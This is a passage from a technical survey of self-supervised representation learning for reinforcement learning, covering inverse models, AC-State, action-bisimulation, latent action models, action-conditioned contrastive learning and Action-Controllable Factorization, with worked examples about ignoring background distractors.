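Each component should therefore determine its own factor and carry little information about the others. For image observations, a separate representation-learning method provides the factors.

They keep λ below 1 (0.1 in their experiments) because an agent sometimes has to move one thing to affect another. Suppose a robot can push a block only with a stick, and the code for the block carries 2 bits of information about the block's position and 2 bits about the stick's. The robot gains nothing by learning to push the block if λ = 1, but gains 1.8 bits if λ = 0.1. Keeping λ below 1 is one way to relax the strict independence that Thomas and colleagues had worried about.

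Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, argue that penalising mutual information does not directly prevent side effects. If a robot knocks over a vase under every code, the broken vase gives no information about the code and incurs no penalty. They instead penalise any change in a variable that the skill is not supposed to affect. Adding this penalty to skill-discovery algorithms roughly tripled the number of different states that sequences of skills reached. But the penalty compares the states at the start and end of a skill, as selectivity does for a single step, so in the room example it would also count the television's changes as side effects of the agent's behaviour.

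## Inverse models: keeping what reveals the action

Selectivity counts every change in the features, so a moving background lowers the score. The background usually doesn't matter for an inverse model, which has to guess the action between two successive observations, o and o′. The loss is

L = −log₂ q(a | φ(o), φ(o′))

where q is the probability the model gives to the action a that the agent actually took. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together. It needs no labels except the actions, which the agent can record for itself.

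### Why the television drops out

Suppose the environment splits into s, which includes everything relevant to control, and e, which evolves by itself. Bayes' rule gives the best possible guess of the action:

P(a | s, e, s′, e′) = P(s′ | s, a) P(e′ | e) P(a | s) / [ P(e′ | e) × sum over all actions b of P(s′ | s, b) P(b | s) ]

The term P(e′ | e) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Seeing the television therefore never improves the guess about the action, whether it shows a fixed loop or random flicker. This assumes the agent chose its actions without regard to the television.

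In the room, the agent's five actions are equally likely, so their entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The loss stays at 2.32 bits if the encoder records only the television. If it records only the agent's position, the loss falls to zero in the middle of the floor, because each step moves the agent differently and only pressing the switch leaves it in place. Beside a wall, an agent that hasn't moved may have pressed the switch or walked into the wall. The encoder needs the lamp only there, to tell the two apart, and recording it lowers the loss by 0.4 bits.

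The door helps even less in predicting the action. Suppose the agent stands in front of the closed door and no other wall is next to the agent. If neither its position nor the lamp changes, it must have tried to step towards the door, so the inverse model can infer the action without information about the door. A one-step inverse model can therefore fail to encode a factor that matters for control.

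The cancellation shows that the encoder can drop the television, but an encoder that copied the whole picture would reach the same loss. Something else has to limit how much the encoder keeps.

### Merging opposite sides of a ring

A one-step inverse model can also fail to distinguish places that the agent can move between. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* illustrates this with six states in a ring. In a slightly extended version, an agent in a ring of six rooms can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or wait. Suppose the encoder labels rooms 1 and 4 as A, rooms 2 and 5 as B, and rooms 3 and 6 as C.

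A clockwise move always leads from A to B, from B to C or from C to A. An anticlockwise move does the reverse, and waiting leaves the label unchanged. The inverse model can therefore predict every action correctly, with zero loss. But the agent cannot tell which side of the ring it is on, and a plan to get from room 1 to room 4 would have no steps because the two rooms share a label.

Looking two steps ahead exposes the mistake. From room 1, the agent can reach room 2 in exactly two steps by moving clockwise and waiting, in either order. It can reach room 5 only by moving anticlockwise twice. If both rooms have the label B, the three possible first actions are equally likely, and the loss is 1.58 bits. Giving the rooms separate labels reduces the average loss to 0.67 bits.

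### AC-State

The method that paper introduced, AC-State (short for "agent control-endogenous state"), uses this idea to find the smallest state containing everything relevant to control. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The agent acts at random and records its observations and actions.
2. The program picks a time t and a gap k, between 1 and a maximum K.
3. It encodes the observations at times t and t + k, and predicts the action at time t from the two codes and k.
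4. It adjusts the networks to reduce the prediction error while a bottleneck limits what the codes can hold.
5. After training, it counts how often each action leads from one code to another. The counts give a map that the agent can use for planning.

The bottleneck has two parts. The first penalises the encoder for keeping information about the image, and the second replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. In theory, the method should choose the encoder that uses the fewest codes among those with the lowest prediction loss. The two parts approximate that choice.

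The model has to predict only the first of the k actions. The later actions are random, so this prediction is often uncertain, but two states must have different codes whenever they imply different probabilities for the first action.

The proof of the guarantee first shows that the television's term cancels for any k, so the true control-endogenous state is enough to reach the lowest loss. It then shows that no coarser grouping of observations reaches that loss. This second part depends on finding an earlier state from which the agent could reach either of two later states in the same number of steps, but only by different first actions. An encoder that merged the two later states would make the first action harder to predict.

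The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a policy that tries every action in every state and doesn't depend on the background. Each observation must identify the state. The control-endogenous state must take finitely many values and change deterministically, and the agent must be able to get from any value to any other within D steps. These conditions exclude continuous control and irreversible changes, such as breaking a vase.

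#### The robot arm, the mazes and the house

The first test used a real robot arm that moved among nine positions, with walls blocking some of the moves. The researchers collected 14,000 samples over six hours while a television, flashing lights, toy birds and passing people filled the background. They then measured how well the arm's position could be read from the code, and how far the learned transitions differed from the true ones:

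| Method | Accuracy for the arm's position | Error in the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Forward model that generates images | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Both inverse models discarded the background. The one-step model lost accuracy because it merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicted.

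The second test showed nine mazes side by side, each with its own randomly moving agent. AC-State received the actions of one agent and learned its position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples, while ignoring the other eight. In a harder version, some actions sent the agent back to the start. If a third of actions do this, a random policy has a 1.7% chance of lasting ten steps without a reset. AC-State used its partly learned map to plan routes to rarely visited places, and reached all 68 states within 25,000 samples. Methods based on autoencoders and contrastive learning reached 20 states, and one based on a forward model reached 25.

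This success depended on having some spare codes. With 80 codes, the learned transitions had no error. With 70, the error was 4.4%, and with 50, the agent explored only 81% of the maze.

In the house simulator, AC-State learned from 20,000 steps of random movement. It was the best of the tested methods at identifying the agent's location and at discarding the camera's elevation, which the baselines kept. This test was less demanding in one respect, because the training labels already included the agent's location. The "action" the model had to predict was the next viewpoint in the house.

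### When looking further ahead fails

Levine and colleagues found a gap in the proof. AC-State looks at most D steps ahead, where D is the most steps the agent ever needs to get from one state to another. But for some pairs of states, there may be no starting point from which the agent can reach either one in the same number of steps without exceeding D.

This happens in their four-state example, where D is 3. The agent's choice at the junction can't determine whether it reaches the last state of the long loop or the short loop's only other state until four steps later. For any smaller k, the number of steps alone rules out at least one of those two states. The inverse model is given k, so it never needs the encoder to distinguish them, and the smallest encoder merges them.

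Levine and colleagues call the number of steps needed the "witness distance" and prove that it never exceeds 2D² + D when it is finite. For D = 3 this gives a safe limit of 21 steps, although 4 are enough in the example. They construct environments in which AC-State fails unless it looks about D²/2 steps ahead, so the limit can't be much lower in general.

In some environments, looking further ahead doesn't help. Suppose two loops leave a junction and return to it in three steps, each passing through two other states. The first action determines which loop the agent enters, and k determines how far along it the agent is. The inverse model therefore needs only three codes, "junction", "left loop" and "right loop". But the agent can't tell from those codes whether it will return to the junction at the next step.

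Adding a forward model that predicts the next code fixes this. With the three-code encoder, "left loop" can lead to either "left loop" or "junction", so the forward model makes errors. Giving the two states of the loop separate codes removes those errors. With a forward model alone, the encoder can collapse and give every picture the same code, but the inverse model rules that out here. Choosing the fewest codes still keeps information about the television out of the representation.

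Levine and colleagues named the combined method ACDF and proved that it recovers a correct control-endogenous state, given enough look-ahead steps. They tested it on the nine mazes and on a modified version in which the agent could return to a state only at regular intervals. AC-State and ACDF both succeeded in all 20 runs on the original mazes. On the modified ones, AC-State succeeded in 1 run out of 20 and ACDF in 19.

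They describe the failures as "edge cases", since AC-State needs only one state in which the agent can stay put. The room with the timed door has no such state, because the dial moves on even when the agent and lamp stay the same, and it returns to the same reading only after a full cycle. AC-State's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the room. A forward model does make the encoder keep the door, because the result of stepping towards the doorway depends on the door, and then the timer, because the door's next position depends on the timer.

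The six-room ring has a similar complication. If the agent can't wait, as in the original example, every move takes it from an odd-numbered room to an even-numbered one or back. Rooms 1 and 4 differ only in whether their number is odd, which alternates whatever the agent does. The three labels are then a correct control-endogenous state by Levine and colleagues' definition, so the example shows a real error only if the agent has an action such as waiting.

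### Action-bisimulation

Choosing k is also hard in practice. With a small k, the encoder doesn't represent obstacles until the agent is close to them. With a large k and random actions, the first action has little influence on where the agent ends up, so the encoder has little to learn from. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) proposed learning one-step features first and extending them recursively.

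They adapted the idea of bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states under the same actions. Their version, action-bisimulation, replaces rewards with the features ψ of a one-step inverse model. The distance between two states is

d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s₁) − ψ(s₂)‖₁ + c · E[ W(next state from s₁ under a, next state from s₂ under a) ]

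where E averages over equally likely actions a, and c is a discount between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, measured using d itself. If each action has a certain outcome, W is simply the distance between the two next states.

A second encoder, φ, learns representations whose distances match d. A forward model predicts the next representation for each action, so the program can estimate the second term without simulating long sequences.

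This can recover whether the door is open even if ψ ignores it. When two pictures show the agent in front of the door and differ only in whether it is open, the first term is zero, but stepping towards the doorway leads to different positions, so the second term is positive. When two pictures differ only in what is on the television, both terms are zero at every step.

The discount c determines how much distant things matter. Suppose an agent steps left or right at random in a long corridor, and we compare the corridor with and without an obstacle ahead. The one-step features differ only when the agent is next to the obstacle. Solving the recursion shows that each extra square between the agent and the obstacle multiplies d by r = (1 − √(1 − c²)) / c. Moving the obstacle three squares further away therefore reduces d to 0.2% of its previous value for c = 0.25, 9% for c = 0.75 and 65% for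 c = 0.99. Rudolph and colleagues also saw sensitivity extend further when they raised c, but they warn that very high values can make training unstable.

They also measured how much the representation changed when they added an obstacle at each point on a grid. When the agent was confined to a corridor, only obstacles inside it changed the representation, even though those outside were visible. In a maze, the places where an obstacle made a difference almost exactly matched the places the agent could reach. The recursion predicts this, because an obstacle the agent can never approach doesn't alter the result of any action.

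The researchers then trained encoders on random actions and used them as the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. In Habitat, a realistic simulator in which the agent navigates scanned buildings, action-bisimulation reached a final score of 0.775, compared with 0.772 for the one-step inverse model and 0.728 for an agent with no pretraining. The main benefit was faster learning. The one-step model finished slightly ahead in two simpler environments, but its Habitat scores varied far more, with a reported spread of 0.163 against 0.005 for action-bisimulation.

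A multi-step inverse model did badly in the simpler environments. When the researchers added a video background to one of these environments, the model gave similar representations to states with similar backgrounds, which an ideal inverse model would not do. They suspect this happened because successive video frames are similar. The video background only slightly affected action-bisimulation.

Action-bisimulation still depends on what the one-step model learns. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of a screen that displays the agent's last action in one corner. The inverse model can predict the action from that display alone and ignore everything else, including the agent's position. The bottleneck makes this worse because the display is the most compact source of information about the action.

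### Video without recorded actions

All these methods need a record of what the agent did, which most video lacks. A latent action model tries to infer the missing actions. Its inverse model compresses two successive frames into a short code z, the "latent action", and its forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and z. Training minimises the error in the predicted frame:

L = ‖o′ − g(o, z)‖², where z = h(o, o′)

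Here h is the inverse model and g the forward model. Because z is small, researchers hope it will hold only the change the action caused. They can then train a policy to predict z from a single frame, and use a small amount of labelled data to translate z into real actions.

Replacing the recorded action with the next frame removes the protection against background motion. The forward model can predict a television loop from the first frame, so z need not encode the loop. But the model can't predict random flicker, so any information z carries about the flicker reduces the prediction error.

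*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version with linear networks, in which each frame equals the previous one plus a change caused by the action and a change caused by noise. If neither change is correlated with the previous frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Suppose the code z is a single number, the action causes a change with variance 1, and flicker causes a separate change with variance 4. Storing the action leaves an error of 4, while storing the flicker leaves an error of 1, so training stores the flicker. With no noise and a large enough code, the model recovers the action without labels.

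Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, found the same problem in simulated robots with video backgrounds, camera shake and changing colours. They modified LAPO, a widely copied latent action model from 2023. Their version, LAOM, used frames from several steps ahead, predicted features instead of pixels and enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. These and other changes made a linear readout of the true actions eight times more accurate, but only about doubled the performance of the resulting policies. The larger code had room for both the action and much of the background.

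Labeling 2.5% of the data with true actions during training improved performance 4.2-fold on average. The labels also made smaller codes practical. Cutting the code to 64 numbers reduced performance by 16% with the labels and by 63% without them.

Nikulin and colleagues also trained decoders to reconstruct images from the encoders' representations. A multi-step inverse model trained on recorded actions dropped the background video and the robot's colour, while LAOM kept both, even when trained with the added labels. So a few labels can improve the latent actions without making the encoder discard the background. The multi-step model may have done better here than in Rudolph and colleagues' tests because the data came from skilled agents, whose actions have more consistent long-term effects than random actions.

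*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning (2025)* found that LAPO's performance in the same kind of environment fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds, and by a factor of 4.4 when the camera and colours changed too. Representing the objects in each image separately improved performance by about half in both cases, but did not fully restore it.

#### Does the problem persist in newer models?

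Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved that in a linear model the best latent action always depends on the next frame's background, provided the background varies in every direction of the observation space. They also tested LAPA, a latent action model for robots, on real robot video paired with edited copies in which a different robot made the same movement. They computed the latent action z from a first frame showing the original robot and a second frame showing the other. The forward model's output resembled the other robot, whereas it would have shown the original robot if z had held only the movement. The prediction of the original robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than normal, or about five times the squared error.

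The same work explains why several remedies help. One is to infer z from one version of a scene and use it to predict another version with a different background, so that only the shared movement is useful. Another is to predict something that barely depends on the background, such as the true action. A third is to start from image features that change less with the background than pixels do. In a small grid world with random pixels along the bottom row, Lee and colleagues found that either of the first two remedies was enough to keep the random pixels out of z.

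Several studies from late 2026 report better results from video alone. *DreamX (2026)* found that adding action labels made little difference to its latent actions, and that its model attended to moving hands and grippers. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models (2026)*, a latent action taken from one video made a different agent perform the same movement in a new scene. *LAPT-Scale (2026)* found that clips with similar movements had similar latent actions even when their backgrounds and objects differed.

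These results are good evidence that latent actions can be largely independent of what a scene looks like, but weaker evidence that they are independent of background motion. A model that tracks whatever moves will track the hand if the hand is the main thing moving, but it might also track a passer-by. To test this, researchers would need to hold the agent's movement fixed while varying other motion in the scene.

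Other recent work still treats the background as a problem. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling (2026)* replaced only the background behind an agent and found that LAOM's features changed by up to 38% of the usual difference between two random frames. It proposes learning a compact description of the agent's state together with the latent actions. *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory (2026)* lists problems that limit latent action models, including background changes from camera movement and the copying of future frames into the code.

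Camera movement is especially hard to handle in first-person video because the wearer causes it. Turning the head is an action, but it changes nearly every pixel and can hide a small hand movement. *EgoLAM (2026)* gives the camera's motion to the forward model directly, so z doesn't need to include it. It also trains a second network to predict the camera's motion from z, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. The researchers thus choose which of the person's actions the representation should describe, instead of letting the training signal determine it.

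## Contrastive learning conditioned on the action

A contrastive loss that ignores the agent's actions does not train an encoder to track the lamp. The obvious remedy is to include the action in the score f(s, a, s⁺), where s is a state, a is an action and s⁺ is a candidate future. Training raises the score of the true future above the scores of futures taken from other, random moments.

### What the action adds

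Suppose again that the agent in the room presses the lamp's switch half the time, and otherwise steps in a random direction. If we ignore the partition, each part of the room shares this much information with the same part one step later:

| | Action unknown | Action known |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| agent's position | 4.2 bits | 6 bits |
| door | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| television | 4 bits | 4 bits |

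Knowing the action makes the lamp and the position fully predictable, so encoding both now lowers the contrastive loss, but encoding the television still lowers it as much as before.

The formula for the best possible score shows why. Let x be everything relevant to control and e the background, and suppose the two are independent. The best score is

log [ p(s⁺ | s, a) / p(s⁺) ] = log [ p(x⁺ | x, a) / p(x⁺) ] + log [ p(e⁺ | e) / p(e⁺) ]

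The background's term doesn't depend on the action, but it still helps to distinguish the true future from a random one. For the looping television, it adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits to the score of the right picture. For a television that shows a random picture at every step, p(e⁺ | e) equals p(e⁺) and the term is zero. So, like an ordinary forward model, this loss keeps the predictable part of the background and discards the rest of it.

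### Predicting the next representation

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, used a contrastive loss to train a forward model without reconstructing images. Their model T predicts how the representation z will change after action a, and the loss for one step is

L = d(z + T(z, a), z′) + max(0, 1 − d(z̃, z′))

where d is squared distance and z̃ represents a random state from the data. The first term pulls the prediction towards the true next representation. The second penalises the encoder whenever a random state lies too close to z′, which prevents it from giving every picture the same code.

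They also divided z into slots, one for each object, and used a graph neural network to model the interactions between slots. In one test, five shapes moved around a 5-by-5 grid. They predicted the representation ten steps ahead and checked whether, among many candidates, the prediction was closest to the representation of the true future state. It was in 99.9% of cases, compared with 6.5% for a model based on an autoencoder. The score fell to 24.1% without slots, and to 1.4% when a reconstruction loss replaced the contrastive one.

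The model's input listed each action under the object it moved, which helped the model find the objects. Even so, the two features in each slot matched the object's position only up to a random linear transformation, such as a rotation. Predicting the effects of actions therefore does not by itself separate x from y.

In another test, three bodies moved under gravity with no actions, and the slots still learned to track their positions and velocities. The formula for the best score predicts this, since the bodies' motion is predictable whether or not anyone controls it. The model assumes a deterministic world, and its ten-step score fell from 99.9% to 90.4% when one of the five shapes moved at random.

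### Predicting many steps ahead

Predicting one step ahead can be too easy to teach an encoder much. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, introduced a version of contrastive predictive coding that looks further ahead and takes the intervening actions into account:

1. A recurrent network reads the observations and actions so far and summarises them in a representation b.
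2. The program picks a number of steps k, up to a maximum such as 30. A second recurrent network starts from b and reads the next k actions.
3. A classifier receives the result together with an observation. It learns to output 1 for the observation that really came k steps later and 0 for a random one.

When a prediction 30 steps ahead is conditioned on the agent's actions, the representation only has to capture where one particular route leads, rather than every route the agent might take.

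The researchers tested this in three-dimensional rooms, mazes and landscapes that the agent saw in first person. They trained separate networks to read the agent's position and other facts from b, without letting those networks change b. In visually complex environments, looking further ahead and including the actions gave the most accurate representations, with less computation than predicting the next image. The representations best captured the objects that most influenced what the agent would observe later.

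Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, added a similar loss to a world model for Atari games, alongside a reconstruction loss. Predicting the model's next state was fairly easy because successive states were so alike, so they predicted up to ten steps ahead. Across 26 games, their agent's mean score was 162% of the human level, and its median was 77%. The model identified the right future from details such as the ball's position, the agent's movements and the game score. A displayed score helps even while no action can change it, because it rules out candidate futures from other moments of the game.

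How well this kind of loss handles a moving background should depend on how predictable the background is. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) replaced the reconstruction loss in Dreamer, a well-known world model, with a contrastive loss that included the actions. It compared the two versions on three simulated-robot tasks. They did about equally well against a still background. With coloured balls bouncing behind the robot, the contrastive version matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks. With natural video, it was far better on all three. The larger gain with natural video fits the theory if the video was harder to predict than the balls. But Li measured rewards and not the contents of the representation, and both versions also learned to predict reward, so the features may still have included the balls.

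### Scores that choose actions

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can also use an action-conditioned score to choose its actions. The score was the inner product φ(s, a) · ψ(g), where the encoder φ took the state and action and a second encoder, ψ, took a possible future state g. Training made the score high for true futures and low for random ones. A true future was the state a random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely.

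The best score is log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]. The term p(g) is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score makes the goal g most likely. The score is the logarithm of a value function, apart from a constant for each goal. The agent can learn to reach goals by choosing high-scoring actions, without any other reward. On tasks with image observations, this method beat earlier ones that relied on extra losses or altered copies of the images.

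The choice of contrastive loss can affect which action scores highest. Eysenbach and colleagues mainly used a yes-or-no classifier. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) points out that with InfoNCE, the score that minimizes the loss can include an arbitrary offset that depends on the state and action. Suppose going left makes a goal twice as likely as going right, a difference of 1 bit. An offset of 2 bits in favour of going right would reverse the choice. The paper removes the offset by subtracting the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over random goals. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of InfoNCE that picks out the right state and action for each goal. Any offset then depends only on the goal, so it cannot change which action scores highest.

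This method also benefits from much deeper networks than reinforcement learning usually uses. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the depth from the usual 4 layers to 64 and sometimes 1,024. Going from 4 layers to 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 5 on robot manipulation, more than 20 in long mazes and more than 50 on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often rose in jumps as depth increased. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

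Depth also changed the representation. In a maze where the agent had to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer network seemed to rate places by their straight-line distance from the goal, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the corridors. Extra depth helped little when the agent learned from a fixed dataset instead of exploring. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, among earlier methods, only contrastive learning gained from depth, although Wang and colleagues also saw some gain in a simple imitation method. The paper proposes another self-supervised method and compares a 32-layer version with contrastive networks of up to 64 layers.

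These results provide little evidence about whether contrastive learning finds controllable factors on its own. The agents in the depth experiments received compact lists of numbers instead of images, with 268 numbers for the humanoid. The researchers could also define a goal by a chosen part of the state. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of the robot's position in navigation and the object's position in manipulation. If the goal in our room were just a position, predicting the television would no longer improve the score, but only because a person had left the television out of the goal.

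### Contrasting actions instead of futures

Another approach gives the background its own part of the representation. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses one part whose next value depends on the action and another that evolves by itself, and plans with only the controllable part. It assumes the two parts evolve entirely separately. The timed door doesn't fit this assumption neatly, because it evolves by itself but affects where the agent can go.

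We can also use a score for a state, an action and a future to compare actions, by keeping the observed future and replacing the action instead of replacing the future with a random one. The background's term is then the same for every candidate action, so it cancels, as it does in an inverse model.

This works only if the data do not link the background to the action in some other way. Suppose the agent usually presses the switch when the television shows a cartoon. The television then helps to predict the action, even though pressing the switch does nothing to the television. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) warns that a distractor can look useful to forward and inverse models only because it varies along with things the agent can affect. It proposes intervening on the actions and comparing the results.

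### Action-Controllable Factorization

In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rafael Rodriguez-Sanchez, Cameron Allen and George Konidaris introduced Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which combines both comparisons. ACF is designed to learn a separate feature for each independently controllable factor.

#### One energy for each feature

For each feature i, a network computes a number E(z′ᵢ, a, z), called an energy. In ACF, a higher energy means that the value z′ᵢ is more likely after action a in state z. The energies together define the forward model:

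T(z′ | z, a) ∝ exp( Σᵢ E(z′ᵢ, a, z) )

Each energy depends on the whole current representation but on only one feature of the next one. Adding energies multiplies probabilities, so the model assumes that the features change independently, given the current state and the action.

Write E(z′, a, z) for the sum of the energies. The forward loss is InfoNCE, with the true next representation competing against others from the same batch:

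L_forward = −log [ exp E(z′, a, z) / sum of exp E(z″, a, z) over all candidates z″ ]

The inverse loss uses the same energies, but makes the true action compete against the other actions:

L_inverse = −log [ π(a | z) exp E(z′, a, z) / sum of π(b | z) exp E(z′, b, z) over all actions b ]

Here π is the policy that collected the data, and another network estimates π. Including π accounts for habits such as pressing the switch during cartoons.

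Together these losses encourage the encoder to keep the information needed to predict the effects of actions, but they don't guarantee separate features. For example, *From Pixels to Factors* notes that rotating the features can leave the transition probabilities unchanged.

#### Why the rest of the lamp cancels

To separate the factors, ACF compares each action with a₀, the action that does nothing:

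r = T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀)

where x and x′ are successive images. Take the desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Suppose that each property has a 95% chance of changing when the agent flips its switch, and a 5% chance of changing by itself. The lamp is off, and the agent flips the power switch:

| What happens next | Probability after flipping the switch | Probability after doing nothing | Ratio |
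|---|---|---|---|
| turns on, same colour | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.95 | 19 |
| turns on, new colour | 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 19 |
| stays off, same colour | 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 1/19 |
| stays off, new colour | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.05 | 1/19 |

The second number in each product is the probability of what the colour does. It's the same whether or not the agent touches the power switch, so it cancels, and the ratio depends only on whether the lamp turned on. A television in the background would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, which would also cancel. The factor that converts probabilities of states into probabilities of images cancels too, because it depends on the image and not on the action.

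In terms of energies, the logarithm of the ratio is the sum over features of the difference E(z′ᵢ, a, z) − E(z′ᵢ, a₀, z). Only the power feature's difference must be nonzero if one feature represents the power and another the colour, but both differences must be nonzero if each feature mixes the two.

ACF learns the ratios by training a yes-or-no classifier for each action, again with a correction for the policy. But the training procedure doesn't quite match the derivation. The classifier for the power switch has to distinguish it from every other action, including the colour switch, not only from doing nothing. Suppose the agent flips the power switch, flips the colour switch and does nothing equally often. If the lamp turns on and keeps its colour, the odds that the agent flipped the power switch are 18 to 1. If the lamp turns on and changes colour, the odds are about even, because the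 agent may have flipped the colour switch while the lamp came on by itself. The best classifier would therefore use the colour as well as the power.

*From Pixels to Factors* presents the extra comparisons as an advantage. It conjectures that the classifiers compete, so each comes to rely on the one feature that its own action changes.

#### The identifiability theorem

The paper proves that ACF's features match the true factors if several conditions hold:

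1. **The images determine the state.** The function from states to images is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The possible states form a single connected region of a continuous space.
2. **The encoder loses nothing.** It too is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
3. **Every factor responds to some action.** For each factor, there is an action whose effect differs enough from doing nothing. Formally, the ratio between the two probabilities changes as the factor's next value changes.
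4. **The energies are right.** Each one matches the logarithm of the probability of its feature's next value.
5. **The learned solution is sparse.** For each action, the difference E(z′ᵢ, a, z) − E(z′ᵢ, a₀, z) varies with z′ᵢ for at most one feature i.

Each feature is then a smooth, invertible function of exactly one factor. The features may come in any order, and each may stretch or flip its factor's scale.

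Suppose an agent's true factors are x and y, and one of its actions steps right. The ratio for this action depends only on the next value of x. With the mixed features u = x + y and v = x − y, x is (u + v)/2, so the ratio varies with both u and v, which violates condition 5. More generally, if the ratio depends on only one factor and only one feature, that feature can depend only on that factor. The proof applies this to an action for each factor. Because the space is connected and the functions are smooth, a feature cannot switch from one factor to another partway across the space. The unknown offset in InfoNCE scores doesn't affect this argument because it doesn't depend on the next state.

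The theorem depends mostly on condition 5, which is an assumption about what the network has learned, not about the environment. The theorem shows that a sparse solution is correct, but the claim that training will find one relies on the conjecture about competing classifiers. The number of different actions also matters, because at least one action must affect each factor.

The theorem doesn't cover our room, because no action affects the door or the television, and an invertible encoder cannot drop them. But the main step of the proof applies to one action at a time, so if the other conditions held, a feature singled out by an action on one factor would still depend only on that factor. The remaining features could mix the television with anything else.

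#### Results on four small environments

The researchers trained ACF on 150,000 transitions from each of four environments, using 32-by-32-pixel images. Grid2D, a continuous square, and FourRooms, where the agent can also turn, are the grid worlds mentioned earlier. The other two are the taxi game and DoorKey, which has a key and a locked door.

The experiments compared ACF with three other methods. Generalised contrastive learning (GCL) is a general method for separating factors, DMS is an autoencoder-based method that encourages sparse connections between factors, and Markov state abstractions combine forward and inverse losses but are not designed to separate factors. Each method's settings were tuned with 50 random trials, and each result is the average of five training runs.

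To score a method, the researchers trained a small network to predict each true factor from each feature. They recorded R², the share of the factor's variation that the prediction explained, and corrected it for what the other factors already revealed. They then matched features to factors in the best possible way. The "diagonal" score is the average R² for the matched pairs, and a perfect method would score 1:

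| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.494 |
| GCL | 0.982 | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.402 |
| DMS | 0.632 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| Markov state abstractions | 0.521 | 0.081 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

ACF came first in every environment, but its lead is convincing only in FourRooms. GCL nearly matched it on Grid2D, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap on Taxi and DoorKey. Grid2D is the only one of the four environments that clearly has the continuous space the theorem requires. Taxi breaks the sparsity condition whenever the passenger is on board and moves with the taxi.

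A good average can hide a feature that also carries information about the wrong factor, so the researchers reported the largest R² between any feature and a factor it was not matched to. For ACF this was 0.000 on Grid2D, 0.014 in FourRooms, 0.348 on Taxi and 0.709 on DoorKey. The DoorKey value was the worst of the four methods, with the other three between 0.310 and 0.517. Such high values were not typical, as the average for unmatched pairs was only 0.032. ACF still did best on DoorKey in a second test, which measured how much worse each factor's prediction became when the researchers blanked out one feature at a time.

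DoorKey is difficult partly because the door's position varies between episodes but the agent's actions never affect it. ACF isn't designed to separate such a factor, and the 2025 preprint of *From Pixels to Factors* reports that ACF failed to identify one of the door's coordinates. DMS partly identified the door's position because it also uses the connections between factors and doesn't require the agent to control them.

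#### Which parts of ACF matter?

The researchers also removed parts of ACF one at a time and retrained it on DoorKey. The scores come from the 2025 preprint, where the full method scored 0.565 instead of 0.494, so they are comparable only with each other:

| Version | Diagonal score |
|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 |
| Separate energies, with only forward and inverse losses | 0.486 |
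| Without the policy estimate | 0.463 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 |

Removing the forward loss hurt ACF by far the most. This kind of loss also keeps predictable background in the representation, so ACF depends heavily on an objective that does not specifically favour controllable factors.

The ratio loss, which is the main new idea, made a surprisingly small difference. Removing it reduced performance by 0.057, and the reported uncertainty ranges with and without it overlap. The effect may be small because the inverse loss already compares actions and giving each feature its own energy already discourages some kinds of mixing. It would be useful to repeat this experiment in FourRooms, where ACF's advantage over the other methods was greatest.

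#### Planning with the learned features

To test whether separated features are useful, the researchers froze each encoder and trained models on top of it to predict transitions and rewards in Taxi. One model used all the features to predict each feature. Another first learned which features influenced each feature, then used only those to predict it. The agent then planned by simulating many action sequences in the model and choosing the best.

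Both planning methods tested worked best with the true factors and second best with ACF's features. The model used to find connections between features also did much better with ACF than with the other learned representations, as expected if it depends on features that correspond to separate factors.

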